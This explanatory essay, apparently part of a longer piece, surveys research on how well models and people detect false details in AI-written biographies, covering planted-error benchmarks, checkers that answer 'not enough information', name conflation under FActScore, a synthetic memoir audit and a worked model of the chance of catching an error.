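Two studies tested how well models can find a small false detail in an otherwise accurate text without searching. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) took 1,001 answers from Reddit's AskScience forum and planted an error in each, either by reversing a statement or by swapping one term for another, such as "your DNA" for "your RNA". GPT-4o located 66% of the reversed statements but only 47% of the swapped terms. A swapped term resembles a profile-consistent error, since the replacement comes from the same field.

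The comparison is uneven, however. For a reversed statement, the model had to mark the sentence, but for a swap it had to mark only the term. A mark counted as correct if

characters in both the mark and the error ÷ characters in either ≥ 0.5.

If the error were "Chicago" and the model marked "born in Chicago", the score would be 7/15, or 0.47, and the answer would count as a miss. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, did slightly better on swaps than on reversals, so swaps may not be harder in general. But even when GPT-4o only had to decide whether an answer contained an error, it was right just 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

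Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied newspaper errors for Nikkei, a Japanese publisher. They sorted the errors in 234 of its published corrections and found that the largest group, with 57, involved a wrong name. They then planted similar errors in articles from December 2020. For wrong names, a program replaced the name of a person or place with another of the same kind, changing every mention so that the article would not contradict itself.

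GPT-5.4 reached a word-level F1 of 52% on the planted errors. This measure combines precision, the share of flagged words that were wrong, with recall, the share of wrong words that the model flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A model would score 52% if it flagged half of the wrong words and 54% of the words it flagged were in fact wrong. The score covers several kinds of error, including wrong dates, numbers and Japanese characters, so it does not show how well GPT-5.4 found wrong names. Iwamoto and colleagues also looked at errors that language models had made in answers to Japanese questions. In many of these, the model had replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another.

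Experts also miss planted errors. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. Unassisted, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed about a quarter to a half of the errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable software.

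To save the specialists' time, the researchers gave them mainly important and risky claims to check. Under that rule, a specialist checking a biography would be given a claim about a murder conviction but probably not one about a birthplace.

### When the search finds nothing

A search for the claim about Brenda Johnston may return nothing relevant. To refute it, a checker would need something like a complete list of chemistry teachers for every school in Portland.

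Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, trained a checker that decides at each step whether to search, open a page or stop. It can give four verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information". They state that "not enough information" does not mean a claim is false. That verdict would be the right one on Johnston's teaching career.

But only 282 of the 4,361 examples in the first stage of their checker's training, or about 6%, ended in "not enough information". In the second stage, the researchers gave such examples extra weight because the checker otherwise learned almost nothing from them.

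In a test on claims collected from fact-checking organisations, access to search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 53% to 77%. But its F1 score, averaged equally across the four verdicts, was only 49%, so it must have done much worse on some of the rarer verdicts. On health claims, though, search lowered its accuracy from 61% to 56%.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, show how quickly fact-checkers run out of evidence. They had GPT-5 mini write an encyclopedia of about a million articles from memory, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and then covering the subjects linked in each article. For samples of these articles, another model compared up to ten claims per article with Wikipedia. The last three columns cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia page.

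| Links away from Bush | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| 5 | 56% | 69% | 1% | 30% |
| 6 | 51% | 56% | 1% | 43% |

The first row covers only ten subjects, but the trend continues through the larger samples. The share of claims without enough evidence rose steeply, while the share refuted stayed at 2% or below.

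Saeed and Razniewski also checked claims about 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page against selected websites, such as those of governments and academic publishers. They found usable evidence for 311. Of the claims about those 311 subjects, 58% were supported, under 1% were refuted and 42% remained undecided.

The researchers conclude that the model does not make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the sources leave out true details it gives. Their results can't establish this, because an invented detail about an obscure subject would also count as lacking evidence. Only three of the 30 unsupported claims that Min and colleagues checked more widely were true. Those claims came from a much older model, but they show that it is risky to assume undecided claims are mostly true.

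A verdict of "refuted" may also be wrong. A person reviewed 99 of the comparisons with Wikipedia, 33 for each verdict, and judged only 24 claims in total to be refuted, so at least nine of the model's 33 refutations were mistakes.

Scores that ignore undecided claims can make an invented life look accurate. One of the measures Saeed and Razniewski report is

precision = supported claims ÷ (supported claims + refuted claims).

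Suppose a biography of Brenda Johnston contained ten claims, and a source supported one but no source addressed the other nine. Its precision would be 100%, even though only 10% of its claims would have support. The researchers report the second figure separately.

### True facts about the wrong person

A search for Brenda Johnston may well find other women with the same name. If one of them taught chemistry in Portland, a checker could mark that claim as supported even though the model invented it about a different Brenda Johnston.

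For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, and gave language models passages that often described more than one person with the same name. A Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure. No such person existed, but the biography's FActScore was 100% because Wikipedia supported each claim in it.

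Another biography with a FActScore of 100% introduced John Hemming, a historian and explorer, and then gave him the schooling and physics degree of other men with that name.

Chiang and Lee's revised method groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. Hemming's biography scored 71% under this method. The table shows human scores for 100 biographies from each of three models.

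| Model | Each claim checked separately | Claims checked against one person's page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98% | 92% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 92% | 83% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 78% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu when each claim was checked separately, but lower when the claims all had to be true of the same person. The test used only names shared by more than one person, so it does not show how often models mix people up in ordinary use.

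The remedy works if each person has a page of their own. For somebody without one, such as a doctoral student, a checker must first work out which search results are about the same person. Chiang and Lee suggest following links between a LinkedIn profile, a personal website and a list of publications, but acknowledge that this may fail when the pages contain too little information. Someone like Brenda Johnston may have no profile, website or publications.

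### A book of 366 memories

Even an extensive record can leave most of a person's life undocumented. Heather Renze is the author and subject of *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*. In 2025, OpenAI models drafted a book of 366 first-person daily entries for her, each built around a scene from her life. The models received a template, two sample entries containing facts about her, and a quotation for each day, but not her records.

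A language model then compared each scene with two memoirs, 353,000 words of Renze's published writing and talks, and several other records.

| Verdict | Meaning | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the scene | 12 |
| Weak | A real setting or person, but an invented scene | 227 |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records to connect it to | 108 |
| Contradicted | The scene includes a false claim about her life | 19 |

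The records therefore neither confirmed nor contradicted the scenes on 335 days, or 92% of the book. Although the paper describes the scene as invented in its definition of "weak", it acknowledges that a scene missing from the records is unproven rather than false.

One entry said that Renze worked 80-hour weeks at Evernote, a software company. The claim fits what is known about an early employee of a growing company. Her job there is well documented, but fact-checkers can't tell from the records whether she worked those hours.

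One recurring error was easier to settle. Renze nearly died in a car accident as a teenager, but some entries placed it in her adulthood. Others listed children she does not have. When the records left an important point in doubt, she decided it herself, but she did this only four times.

The number of contradictions a checker finds also depends on how much of the record the checker reads. In a later test, two model-based raters judged 240 entries using only excerpts retrieved for each entry. They found no contradictions, although 60 of the entries came from the original book. At the original rate, about three of those 60 would have contained a contradiction.

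The other 180 entries came from newer models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote 60 entries from the same kind of material as in 2025, and the raters could not confirm any of the scenes. GPT-5.4 wrote another 60 after also receiving excerpts from Renze's records, with instructions to use only material the excerpts supported. The raters confirmed 10 of those 60 scenes.

Language models assigned nearly all the verdicts. Two further raters checked a sample of the days and agreed with the original checker 95% and 98% of the time on whether a scene was verified, but only 63% and 82% of the time on the exact verdict, mostly because they drew the line between "weak" and "unverified" differently. The figure of 335 is therefore more reliable than its division into 227 and 108. Most biographies should be easier to check than a memoir full of private scenes.

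### Titles of papers

Paper titles are among the easiest details to check, because catalogues and scholarly indexes list them with their authors. When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper on image classification, a title search would have shown who wrote it. The catalogue at Adam Kalai's university would give the correct title of his dissertation and show that all three chatbots' versions were wrong.

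If no index lists a paper, it is probably invented, particularly if it is supposed to be recent and from a major journal. A missing entry is weaker evidence of invention for an old report or a paper in a language that the indexes cover poorly. Even if the title is listed, the paper may be by someone else with the same name.

### The chance of catching an error

Whether somebody catches an error depends on both the decision to check and the evidence available:

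chance of catching an error = chance that somebody checks it × chance that the check is decisive.

A check is decisive here if it shows that the claim is false. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| False claim | Checked | Decisive if checked | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's birthplace | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| A stranger's former employer | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| A stranger's murder conviction | 80% | 70% | 56% |

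In this example, readers check the stranger's employer three times as often as the celebrity's birthplace but catch the error only about a third as often. They catch the invented murder conviction much more often because it alarms them and because a real case would have left a public record.

Software that checked every claim would raise the chance of catching the celebrity's wrong birthplace from 9.5% to 95%, but the chance of catching the stranger's wrong employer would reach only 10%. If the software misread decisive evidence a third of the time, these chances would fall to about 63% and 7%. Better software would therefore help much more with the birthplace than with the employer, which would require better records to check.

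An invented biography contains many false details, however, and disproving one may be enough to discredit the rest. If a reader checked ten details and each check had an independent 10% chance of disproving the detail, the chance of disproving at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If 30% of readers did this, about 20% of all readers would discover that the biography was unreliable, twice the chance of catching the celebrity's wrong birthplace. But if the person has left almost no public record, all ten searches will probably find nothing.

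Readers could also disbelieve everything about a stranger that they can't confirm by searching. In the example, that would raise the chance of rejecting the false employer from 3% to as much as 30%. But they would also reject many true statements.
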